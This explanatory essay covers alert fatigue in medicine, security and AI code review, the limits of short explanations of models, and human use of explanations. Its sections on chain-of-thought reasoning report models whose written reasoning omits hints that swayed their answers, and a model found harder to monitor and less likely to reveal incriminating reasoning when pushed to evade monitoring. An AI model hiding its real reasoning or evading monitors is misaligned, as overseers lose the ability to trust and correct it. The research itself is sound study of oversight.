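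The researchers examined the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York from January 2010 to June 2013. The software had shown them about 1.27 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19 percent of the reminders. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1 percent of the drug warnings, a rate that could hardly fall further, so the reminders are more informative.

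- Clinicians with more patient visits a year were no less likely to accept reminders.
- For each additional reminder per visit, acceptance was 30 percent lower.
- For each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats (the same reminder to the same clinician about the same patient within a year), acceptance was 10 percent lower.
- Of six newly introduced reminders, only one showed an early peak in acceptance followed by a decline. It concerned flu vaccination for older patients, many of whom had probably had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season.

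Ancker and colleagues conclude that overload fits the data better than desensitisation. But six reminders are weak evidence against desensitisation, and the researchers cite an earlier study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks.

The 30 percent figure also needs care because it comes from comparing different clinicians, not from following the same clinicians as their reminders increased. For example, a clinician who sees three reminders per visit and accepts 20 percent of them accepts 0.6 per visit. With four reminders and an acceptance rate 30 percent lower, or 14 percent, the clinician would accept 0.56 per visit. That is nearly as many as before, so most of the fall in the rate could reflect a limit on how much fits into one visit. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit also accepted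 more reminders, which does not fit well with the overload explanation. The researchers suspect that some unmeasured difference between patients explains this.

The finding on repeats suggests that removing them would be a more practical remedy. About a quarter of a typical clinician's reminders were repeats. Clinicians overrode 88 percent of repeats for the same patient when they had overridden the first reminder, compared with 52 percent when they had accepted it. Someone who has already considered and rejected a reminder usually learns nothing from seeing it again. This remedy would reduce the volume without hiding any warning completely, although a reminder that was irrelevant in January may be relevant by June.

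These results apply to messages that software generates from a patient's record. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (Xie, Liu and He, 2026) treats bedside monitor alarms separately because they come from sensors and call for different responses.

### What an override means

Earlier studies of medication alerts found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of them. But an override is a mistake only if the warning applied to the patient and the clinician had no good reason to ignore it.

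Override rates can differ greatly even for one type of alert in one organisation. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (Massmann, Petry and colleagues, 2025) covers 2,361 alerts at Sanford Health, a US health system. The alerts warned that a patient's genes slow the breakdown of certain common painkillers, such as ibuprofen. Clinicians overrode 37 percent of the alerts overall, but 4 percent in emergency care, 52 percent in family and internal medicine, and 57 percent in rheumatology.

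Much of this variation probably comes from differences between patients. Clinicians accepted 96.1 percent of the alerts for patients who had no earlier prescription for one of these painkillers, but only 25.1 percent when the last prescription was less than 409 days old. The researchers chose the 409-day limit by looking at the same data, so the exact contrast may not hold elsewhere. The pattern still makes sense, because a prescriber may know that a patient has taken the drug for years without trouble.

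Acceptance is an equally imperfect measure. Massmann and colleagues counted an alert as accepted if the clinician removed the painkiller, changed its dose or ordered a different painkiller. The alternatives included opioids, which some patients would have received anyway as part of a standard set of orders.

A randomised trial shows that an override rate may be a poor measure of an alert's effect. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports what primary care doctors did with 1,243 alerts about patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. The alert recommended a drug or a higher dose, with the order already filled in. Doctors overrode 59.6 percent of the alerts and postponed another 14.6 percent.

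Most doctors gave reasons that seem sensible for not following the recommendation: they wanted to measure the blood pressure again, read the patient's records or talk to the patient. Some wrote that the patient had reacted badly to the recommended drug before. The alert appeared as soon as a doctor opened the record, and one doctor complained that they hadn't met the patient yet.

Despite these overrides, doctors who saw the alerts placed the recommended orders more often than doctors who didn't (49.9 percent against 34.6 percent), and their patients' blood pressure fell more. Many doctors seem to have closed the alert after reading it and followed its advice later. In four other cases, a doctor appears to have ordered a drug through the alert by mistake. A hospital that judged the alert by its acceptance rate would have counted the mistaken orders as successes and the later orders as failures.

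### Ranking security alerts

Analysts in security operations centres, who watch an organisation's computers for signs of attack, have to find very rare events. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large centre where only about 0.01 percent of daily alerts, or about ten in every 100,000, were linked to true attacks. If a second algorithm screened 100,000 such alerts, catching 90 percent of the real ones and wrongly keeping 5 percent of the false ones, it would keep nine real alerts and about 5,000 false ones. Analysts would have to read more than 500 alerts for each real one. Some cope by suppressing whole categories of alert or by reading only those labelled high severity, which leaves gaps that attackers can exploit.

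A better ranking could make fuller use of what the alerts already contain. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outgoing traffic may each be harmless, but all three on the same computer within a day suggest that someone has broken in and is copying data. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, turned this idea into a score with five components:

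- the severity that the author of the detection rule assigned to the alert;
- the number of alerts on the same computer at around the same time;
- the number of different types of alert among them;
- how rarely this type of alert occurs;
- how irregularly it occurs, since scheduled maintenance tends to produce alerts at fixed intervals.

They tested weighted averages of the five on eight sets of alerts. For each set, they took the weights from the other seven, so the test alerts could not influence the weights. On average, a true alert ranked above a false one 92 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent when they ranked by severity alone.

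The benefit is clearest when analysts can read only a tenth of the alerts. In a set of 9,186 alerts, 44 of them true, the combined score placed 43 of the true alerts in the top tenth, while the severity ranking placed 28.6 there on average. In a set of 1,819 alerts, 51 of them true, the combined score placed 50 in the top tenth and the severity ranking placed 7.7. Picking a tenth of that set at random would have found about five, so its severity labels helped very little.

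All the attacks in the eight sets were simulated, and only one set contained the normal activity of a real company. Real alerts may also be harder to rank because true ones are much rarer. At the centre where 0.01 percent of alerts were true, the top tenth of 100,000 alerts would still be 10,000 alerts, at most ten of them true.

The best version of the score also delays analysts, because it uses alerts that come after the one it is ranking as well as those before it. With a one-hour window, they would have to wait half an hour. When Uetz and colleagues used only earlier alerts, the average fell from 92 to 75 percent, barely better than severity alone. They describe this drop as manageable, but a centre that has to respond immediately would lose most of the advantage. The study involved no analysts, so it measured the quality of the ranking but not whether people would trust it or feel less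 fatigued. Ndichu and colleagues report that few of the 87 main studies in their survey tested a system in actual operation.

Institutions also have to decide what happens to alerts that nobody reviews. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) uses a simulation to argue that reviewing every alert can make detection worse. When analysts reviewed every alert instead of 12 percent of them, the share of attacks the system acted on fell from 97.1 to 88.5 percent, and the share of harmless events it acted on fell from 12.6 to 0.7 percent.

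Detection falls as analysts review more alerts because the simulation assumes that the system acts automatically on every unread one. Analysts recognise 90 percent of the attacks they review, so each review creates a chance of wrongly dismissing an attack. If unread alerts led to no action, detection under the same formula would rise from about 11 percent to 89 percent as analysts reviewed more. Automatic action may suit a response that causes little disruption and is easy to reverse, such as briefly disconnecting a computer, but it would be much harder to justify for an investigation of a family.

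### Reviewing code written by AI

Software companies face a related problem when AI systems produce work that people have to check. A programmer who wants to change a company's code usually submits a pull request, which a colleague reads before the change is merged into the shared code. AI tools speed up the writing but don't give the colleague more time to read.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies this process at a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked the engineers to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. The company supplied AI tools without spending limits. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90 percent of new pull requests as written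 by AI.

The estimate of the effect on output compares each developer's monthly pull requests before and after they began using AI, relative to colleagues whose use did not change in the same months. Output rose by about 12 percent at first and continued to rise with use. The main estimate for April 2026 is 1.46 times the earlier level. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, and other methods gave smaller effects, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

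The findings on review are descriptive because they follow one company over time, with no comparison group. Compared with early 2025, there were 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent.

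Percentages alone hide how much work people were still doing. The table applies them to a company that starts with 1,000 pull requests.

| What people did with the request | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it and wrote a comment | 390 | about 650 |
| Approved it without a comment | 500 | about 1,460 |
| Did not review it | 110 | about 990 |
| Total | 1,000 | 3,100 |

People commented on about two thirds more requests than before, but the number that nobody reviewed grew ninefold. Someone who approved a request without commenting may have read it carefully or not at all, and the records don't show which. The median request also grew from 35 to 61 changed lines.

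The usual indicators of quality changed little. The share of requests that the company merged fell from 91 to 85 percent, and the share of requests that undid an earlier change, known as reverts, declined slightly. In the 7 or 14 days after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to fix a bug in the same part of the company's code than to add a new feature there.

This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because a lot of broken code would probably have forced the company to undo many more changes. It is weak evidence that the reduced review did no harm. The merge rate shows how many changes passed review, and it can stay high because review has become more lenient. A revert happens only when someone notices a fault and decides to undo the change instead of repairing it. Neither indicator covers outages, undiscovered security holes, or code that will be hard to maintain.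 The check on bug fixes counts only fixes by the original author and can't show whether they were in the same code.

One possible concern is that bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6-fold by April 2026, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. The researchers had no access to the company's records of reported faults, so they can't tell whether developers were finally fixing old defects or fixing new ones in code written by AI.

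## Why a short explanation of a complex model leaves something out

If someone can state the algorithm's rule briefly, reviewers who can't read every flag can instead learn the rule once and then concentrate on the cases it handles badly. But most possible rules can't be stated briefly.

Suppose an algorithm answers yes or no based on ten yes-or-no facts. The facts can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and a rule gives an answer for each combination, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules. There are fewer than 2¹⁰¹ explanations of at most 100 bits, which is roughly the information in 20 random letters. Each explanation can describe only one rule exactly, so fewer than one rule in 2⁹²³ has an exact explanation this short. Even explanations of up to 1,000 bits, nearly enough to list all 1,024 answers, could exactly describe only about one rule in eight million.

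Tolerating some mistakes doesn't help much. Tossing a coin for every answer would already match a rule on about half of the combinations. But any given explanation matches fewer than 2⁸³¹ rules on at least three quarters of them, so all the 100-bit explanations together reach that accuracy for fewer than one rule in 2⁹².

### From all rules to one model

A counting argument shows that most rules have no short explanation, but it doesn't show whether a particular model has one. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, addresses this question using Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. For example, a very short program can produce a million "yes" answers in a row, but almost certainly no program much shorter than the full list of results can reproduce a million coin tosses.

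Rao treats a model as a function f that turns inputs into outputs, and an explanation as a function g that approximates f and is simple enough for people to interpret. "Simple enough" means that the Kolmogorov complexity of g, written K(g), is no greater than some limit k. The explanation error is the smallest error that any explanation within this limit can achieve:

ε(k) = smallest error between f and g, over all g with K(g) ≤ k

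The error can be measured as the average over the cases that occur or as the largest error on any possible case. Raising the length limit never increases the error, which reaches zero once the limit is large enough to fit the shortest program that computes the model.

The central result is the complexity gap theorem. If K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a fixed constant, f and g give different outputs for at least one input. If g matched f on every input, the program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not exceed K(g) by more than that constant.

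The theorem guarantees only that the explanation differs from the model on at least one input. For a model that answers yes or no, the largest error is 1 if even one answer differs, so it is the same for an explanation that fails once and one that fails half the time. The average error can distinguish them. Rao claims that it is above zero for every simpler explanation, but it can be zero. For example, a hospital model might have a special instruction for patients who are both under 18 and over 65. Leaving out the instruction gives a shorter explanation that differs from the model, but the average error is zero because no such patient exists. Rao's claim can fail whenever the inputs on which the explanation and the model differ have probability zero.

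### Why more inputs make it harder

Many models output a number that changes gradually as their inputs change. Rao considers models with d inputs, each between 0 and 1, where moving the inputs by a distance s changes the output by at most L × s. One way to explain such a model is to divide the space of possible inputs into equal cells and state one output for each. To keep the error within δ, the explanation needs L√d / (2δ) cells along each side, rounded up. The table shows how many cells this takes when L = 1 and δ = 0.1.

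| Inputs | Cells along each side | Cells in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 64 |
| 5 | 12 | 248,832 |
| 10 | 16 | about 1.1 trillion |

These lengths apply to one kind of explanation, and another kind may be far shorter. For example, a model that outputs the average of its ten inputs meets the same conditions, and a single sentence describes it completely. Rao also derives a lower limit, meant to show that the exponential growth is unavoidable, but this limit grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. For ten inputs, it is roughly 33 bits.

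Another counting argument shows that this growth is still unavoidable for some models. If we divide the ten-input space into 4¹⁰ cells, or about a million, and let the output either rise or dip by 0.125 in the middle of each, every combination of rises and dips is a different model. Any two of these models differ by 0.25 somewhere, so no explanation can be within 0.1 of both. Each model therefore needs its own explanation, and nearly all of these explanations must be about a million bits long.

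Real data may be simpler than the number of inputs suggests, because inputs tend to vary together. Rao calculates that if 1,000 inputs vary in only ten independent ways, the exponent falls from 1,000 to ten. Even an exponent of ten can be too large, as the last row of the table shows.

### One case at a time

A global explanation has to match the model everywhere, while a local one has to match it only near a particular case. Any global explanation also works locally, so the best local explanation of a given length is at least as accurate near that case as the best global one. It can also be much shorter. If L, the maximum rate at which the output changes, is 1, the output can't change by more than 0.1 within a distance of 0.1, so "the output here is about 0.4" may be enough. Rao claims that explanations of larger neighbourhoods are almost as short, but the proof omits the length needed to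 store a different output for each part of the neighbourhood. The proof holds only up to a distance of δ/L, within which the output changes by at most δ.

People can easily apply a local explanation too widely. Suppose a lender calculates

score = 50 + 3 × (years at current address) − 20 × (late payments)

and accepts anyone with at least 45. An applicant with two years at the address and one late payment scores 36. The lender could truthfully say that the late payment led to the refusal, because the applicant would otherwise have scored 56. But someone with one late payment and ten years at the same address scores 60 and gets the loan. An employee who had seen only the first explanation might expect the lender to refuse both.

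### What holds for trained models

A trained model takes far less space to store than a rule that assigns a random answer to each combination of inputs. The Allegheny hotline's tool uses 126 variables. If they were all yes-or-no facts, a random rule would need a table with 2¹²⁶ entries. The tool only adds up weighted variables, and storing 126 weights at 32 bits each takes about 4,000 bits. A large neural network may have billions of weights, but these also take up far less space than a table of all its possible answers.

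The counting argument therefore doesn't prove that any particular trained model lacks a short explanation. Computing the model's Kolmogorov complexity would show whether it has a short exact explanation, but no general procedure can do this.

Program length is also a poor measure of how well people understand something. For example, a short program could multiply a case number by 7,919, divide the result by 1,009 and approve the case if the remainder is even. Hardly anyone could predict the decision from the case number. A street directory is long, but anyone can use it. Rao suggests future research on measures of complexity that better fit human thinking.

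If no exact version of a model is simple enough for people to understand, any explanation they can understand will differ from the model on some inputs. The explanation's designers can try to confine these errors to rare or unimportant cases, and an institution can check how well they succeeded by comparing the explanation's answers with the model's. If the two agree on all of 1,000 randomly chosen cases, the institution can be 95 percent confident that they disagree on less than 0.3 percent of all cases. At the hotline's 80 decisions a day, a rate just under 0.3 percent would still mean a disagreement about every four days.

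Rao's proof doesn't establish the paper's stronger conclusion, that no system of regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can interpret and negligible error. The proof allows for an explanation that gives one wrong answer in a billion cases, which is negligible by most standards. Rao's definition of an explanation also excludes short statements that are exactly true but can't stand in for the whole model, such as "You would have scored 56 without the late payment". European law has come to favour statements of this kind.

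### The right to an explanation of a credit score

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided it. According to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, the Administrative Court of Vienna held that the customer should receive, among other things, the data behind the score and the mathematical formula.

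The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on the case (C-203/22) in February 2025. According to its press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), neither merely handing over an algorithm nor describing every step in detail is a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that customers can understand which of their data it used and how. The CJEU suggested that it could be appropriate to tell them how far different data would have changed the result.

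The imaginary lender could tell its rejected applicant that removing the late payment would bring the score to 56, and that three more years at the same address would bring it to 45. Both statements are short and true. If the late payment is a clerical error, the applicant would know to dispute it.

But a customer can't tell from these statements that one late payment counts as much as nearly seven years at an address, or whether the lender's rule puts recent immigrants at a disadvantage. To investigate that disadvantage, someone would need the formula or the results for many applicants. A complete formula serves a different purpose from a useful answer to one customer, and the ruling concerns what the customer needs in order to understand and challenge the decision.

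If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. The CJEU also held that national law may not set a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

Rao warns that laws requiring "full explainability" are impossible to satisfy. The CJEU did not require it, and its approach is closer to Rao's recommendation that regulators set different requirements for different purposes, since an auditor needs different information from the person the decision affects.

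### Reasons in a model's own words

A credit formula produces only a score, so a person has to write the explanation, but language models can generate their own explanations. Many write a "chain of thought", a series of reasoning steps, before giving an answer. This text is faithful if it states what produced the answer. Like any short explanation, it can leave things out, but it can also present reasons that played no part in the answer.

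A common test of faithfulness changes an input and checks whether the written reasoning mentions the change. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, carried it out in four steps:

1. Give a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that favours a different, randomly chosen answer, for example by attributing that answer to a Stanford professor.
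3. Keep only the questions for which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Use a second model to check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. If it doesn't, count the reasoning as unfaithful.

Researchers tested three fairly small models on three sets of questions with three kinds of hint. In every combination, the hint was missing from the reasoning in at least 80 percent of the cases where the model switched its answer, in line with earlier studies. It was almost always missing when it was a line of metadata or black squares marking an answer. These percentages are approximate, because the model used to check the reasoning agreed with the researchers' own judgments only 80 percent of the time.

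Zaman and Srivastava argue that many of these explanations are incomplete rather than unfaithful. A model performs too many operations at once for a few sentences to report them all. To test whether the written reasoning influenced the answer, the researchers replaced it with three dots. In many settings, this changed the answer in more than 20 percent of the cases that the hint test had counted as unfaithful, and in one setting it did so in 60 percent. The reasoning had contributed to those answers even though it didn't mention the hint.

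The hint may also affect the answer through the text the model writes. A professor's opinion can lead a model to write arguments for answer B, and these arguments can then lead it to choose B. Zaman and Srivastava found evidence of such indirect effects. The arguments would have contributed to the model's answer, but a reader would not learn why the model wrote arguments for B.

They also generated many responses to each question. For one model, the chance that at least one response in 16 mentioned the professor rose to nearly 90 percent, which they take as a sign that the missing hints mostly resulted from selection. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model that mentions a hint only 13 percent of the time has an 89 percent chance of doing so at least once in 16 independent attempts. A user normally reads only one response. Extra attempts made little difference for the hints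 in metadata and black squares.

An omission can harm someone who has to act on the answer, whether we call the explanation unfaithful or incomplete. Suppose a doctor gives a model a patient's X-ray report and adds that they suspect pneumonia. The model's answer follows the doctor's suspicion, but its written reasoning cites only the X-ray. The doctor will take this for independent confirmation and count their own opinion twice. The professor hint tests for a very similar influence.

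Results also vary between models. *Lie to Me* (2026), a paper on the faithfulness of reasoning models, cites an earlier comparison in which three models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than their ordinary counterparts. That comparison used only hints that appealed to a model's tendency to agree with the user. The paper also separates faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well a reader can detect what they need to know about the model's behaviour from its reasoning. Reasoning can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it omits key factors.

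A newer model can be harder to monitor than the one it replaces. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely available model to date. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its chain of thought is less likely to include incriminating information. The overview gives no figures, and the findings come largely from tests in which the company pushed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond examining the chain of thought.

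Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes Astra's looped architecture, in which data pass through the same layers of the network several times. This allows more calculation between one written word and the next. Several safety experts told the magazine that they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies following its example and taking the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called on OpenAI to lead efforts towards an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

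### What a model can put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied which internal states of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 can influence what it reports. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they identified the pattern of internal activity that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that word, immediately or later. "J-space" is their name for the activity that a small number of these patterns can reproduce.

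To test the role of the J-space, researchers recorded the model's activity for a concept, such as a particular sport, and split it into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the variance. They then prompted the model to choose an item from a category and name it, and replaced part of the activity for the chosen item with the corresponding part for a different item. The new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials when they replaced only the J-space part, and in 5 percent when they replaced only the remainder.

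Variance does not measure how much something influences an answer, so the other 93 percent is not necessarily hidden reasoning. The J-space, which accounts for the remaining 7 percent, strongly influences some kinds of reasoning. In one example, the model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The text never named the animal, but the pattern for "spider" appeared inside the model, and replacing it with the pattern for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the research, reports that removing the J-space's most active contents reduced performance on multi-step reasoning almost to zero, although the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts.

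A model making a complicated decision passes through intermediate states that it could put into words, which is encouraging for anyone who wants it to explain the decision. But it may not write those steps down. When Gurnee and colleagues instructed a model to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence, patterns for "nine" and then "seven" appeared internally, though the output was only the copied sentence.

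Other information affects the output without passing through the J-space. In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered that the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, so the continuation depended on the passage's real language even though the model had named the wrong one.

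A test of line lengths showed a similar split. The model continued a text and broke the lines at about the right width, although no numbers appeared in its J-space. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and in one example the answer was 46. Replacing the numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed this answer to 65 but did not affect where the model broke its lines. Asking the model about its behaviour can therefore start a new calculation, and the answer may describe that calculation instead of the one that produced the behaviour.

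These two experiments used only eight and eleven passages, and the researchers altered the model's internal activity in ways that wouldn't happen in normal use. The method also finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, which is a word or part of a word in the model's vocabulary. Anthropic calls the method imperfect but notes that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently replicated some of the findings on another model.

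A hospital can test what an answer depended on instead of relying on the model's stated reasons. It could run the model with and without the doctor's suspicion of pneumonia and show the doctor whether the answer changes. This is the faithfulness test without its last step, and it provides the kind of information the CJEU suggested for credit scores.

Changing one input at a time can miss reasons that overlap. Suppose a model flags any family with a record of either an earlier injury or an earlier removal of a child, and one family has both. Deleting either record alone doesn't remove the flag, so neither seems to matter. Testing combinations of deletions would reveal the mistake, but ten facts have 1,023 combinations to test.

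## How much detail about one case a person can use

An accurate explanation can still lead to a worse decision, because someone has to read it and work out what it implies, often in time they would otherwise have spent on the case. Information overload can happen even within a single case, when a person has so much detail that they decide worse than they would with less. This differs from alert fatigue, which comes from too many warnings.

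### Apartment prices with the formula on display

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 online participants estimated apartment prices, nearly all of them with help from a model that added up weighted features of each apartment. In the first experiment, everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the researchers varied only how they presented the model. The model used either two of the facts, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or all eight. In the "clear" conditions participants saw the model's weights, and in the "black-box" conditions they saw only its predicted price. The researchers picked apartments for which the two models gave the same rounded price, so the advice was the same in all four conditions. A fifth group had no model.

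For each apartment, participants with a model guessed its prediction, saw it, and then estimated the price themselves. Those with the clear two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, but their own estimates were no closer to the model's than those of people with the black-box eight-feature model. On ordinary apartments, following the model more closely would have helped, because it was more accurate than the participants in every condition.

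The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, so the two extra bathrooms added $700,000, almost as much as the apartment's 726 square feet. Participants with a model overestimated the price compared with the group that had none. Those who could see the weights corrected the model less than those who could not, even though the formula on their screens contained the cause of the mistake.

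For an apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw the model's weights stayed about as close to its prediction as the others did, but they estimated the real price less accurately. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices reduced to a tenth, gave much the same results as the first.

### Was it overload?

The researchers suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the odd layout. In a third experiment, participants estimated all the prices on their own before they knew there would be a model, then revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. This time, those who saw the weights corrected the model's mistakes about as well as those who didn't. They may have been more likely to notice the extra bathrooms because they had already looked at each apartment by itself.

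The fourth experiment tested this idea with 800 people, all using the two-feature model. Half saw a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among people who didn't see the message, those shown the model's weights again corrected it less than those given a black box. Both groups corrected the model more when they saw the message, and the difference between them was no longer significant.

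This fits the overload explanation but doesn't prove it. The clear model in this experiment displayed only two weights, which is not much to read. People may instead have found the price more convincing because they could see how the model had calculated it. A message telling them exactly what was odd would have helped under either explanation. The first two experiments give the overload explanation some support, since people with the clear eight-feature model did worst at guessing its predictions, following them and estimating prices. But the researchers had not planned to test for this pattern and noticed it only afterwards.

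Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that an institution could flag unusual cases, ask people for their own estimate first, or keep the formula hidden until someone asks for it. They also note that they used the visible weights to find apartments the model would misprice. A formula may therefore be more useful to someone checking a model before an institution adopts it than to someone using the model on one case after another.

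### Explanations compared with a confidence score

Many early studies reported that explanations improve people's decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) lists eight of these studies and notes that in every one the algorithm would have done better alone. In its summary of the apartment research, the average error was $331,000 for people alone, $232,000 for people with the model and $200,000 for the model alone. In such cases, an explanation can improve people's decisions merely by persuading them to agree with the algorithm more often.

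The researchers therefore chose tasks at which people and the algorithm were about equally good. Participants classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The algorithm was right on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the questions. They recruited 1,626 people, and about 100 in each condition passed the screening and completed the task.

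Some participants saw only the algorithm's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words that supported the answer or, for the logic questions, gave a one- or two-sentence argument. Another version also explained the second most likely answer.

When people saw only the algorithm's confidence score, the person and the algorithm together did better than either alone on all three tasks. For beer reviews, joint accuracy was 89 percent, compared with 82 percent for people and 84 percent for the algorithm. Joint accuracy was 88 percent when an explanation of the top answer was added. No explanation significantly improved on the confidence score in any task.

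Explanations made people more likely to accept the algorithm's answer whether or not it was right. When an algorithm is right 84 percent of the time, a gain of one percentage point in people's accuracy on the cases it gets right offsets a loss of about five points on the cases it gets wrong. People can therefore agree with the algorithm modestly more often and get worse at catching its errors while their average accuracy stays the same.

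The confidence score was hard to improve on because it already showed where most of the errors were. In each set of 50 reviews, the algorithm made eight mistakes, seven of them among the 25 reviews on which it was less confident. The researchers tried to use this by explaining both possible answers when confidence was low and only the top one when it was high. People disagreed with the algorithm more on the uncertain reviews, but they still had to work out which answer was right, and their accuracy did not improve significantly.

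Explanations written by a person did not significantly improve accuracy on the reviews either, so the quality of the software's explanations was not the only problem. The book reviews were a partial exception, since explaining the top answer made people about 5 percent more accurate when the algorithm was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes were easy for people to see. Participants also learned after every answer whether they had been right, which few workplaces can offer. Without that feedback, people might find it harder to learn how much to trust an explanation or a confidence score.

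### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

The imaginary lender weighs late payments much more heavily than time at an address. If it truthfully tells a rejected applicant that three more years at the same address would be enough for a loan, without mentioning late payments, the applicant might easily and wrongly conclude that it cares most about addresses.

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested for this kind of mistake with 200 participants and four types of explanation:

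- the structure of the model itself;
- a picture of which inputs lead to which prediction;
- a counterfactual, which gives the smallest change that would alter the result, like the lender's statement;
- a ranking of the features by importance.

For each explanation, participants judged one statement about something it conveyed and another about something it left open. They found it easier to recognise what an explanation conveyed than to notice what it left open. The importance rankings and the pictures were the easiest to understand, but they also led to the most unfounded conclusions. People who drew such conclusions tended to be more confident than people who recognised that the explanation didn't support those conclusions.

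All of these explanations were accurate and described simple models, so the mistakes didn't come from the inaccuracy that any short account of a complex model must contain. A user survey would probably have missed the mistakes, because the clearest explanations misled people most, and the people they misled felt sure of themselves. An institution could test for the problem by asking staff what they can and can't conclude from an explanation.

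### When an explanation clashes with experience

When someone registered as unemployed at a public employment service in the European Union, a job counsellor had to assess the risk that the person would still be out of work a year later. An algorithm suggested a low, medium or high risk, which the counsellor could change. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment run there from October 2019 to June 2020. At three job centres, 77 counsellors saw the algorithm's assessment and score. At three others, 79 counsellors also saw six factors behind the assessment, which the researchers obtained with SHAP, a method that divides a prediction into contributions from the individual inputs.

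The algorithm tended to associate a college education with a higher risk of long-term unemployment, while the counsellors seemed to believe the opposite. The researchers inferred this belief from the centres without explanations, where counsellors tended to lower the algorithm's risk assessment for graduates.

A further analysis covered 5,728 cases that the algorithm had rated as high risk. When college education was not among the six factors, counsellors with explanations were 3.5 percentage points less accurate than counsellors without them. When it was among the factors, the gap was 10.4 points wider. Most of this extra loss came from cases in which counsellors changed the algorithm's assessment.

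Wan and colleagues think that seeing college education listed as a risk drew counsellors' attention to a point they disagreed with and away from everything else about the person. For example, a counsellor might have wondered how a degree could hurt someone's chances of finding work and given too little thought to the person's age. The explanation didn't help, because it listed the factor but not the reason it was associated with unemployment.

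The researchers did not measure attention, so this remains a guess. They assigned whole job centres to the two conditions, and there were only six. If graduates' prospects were harder to judge in the three towns with explanations, that could produce the same results. Many of the outcomes fell within the COVID-19 pandemic, when counsellors' experience with graduates may have been a poor guide. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that in other circumstances the counsellors' belief might reflect information the algorithm lacks, and a clash between the two could then improve decisions.

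### Overruling the simpler algorithm

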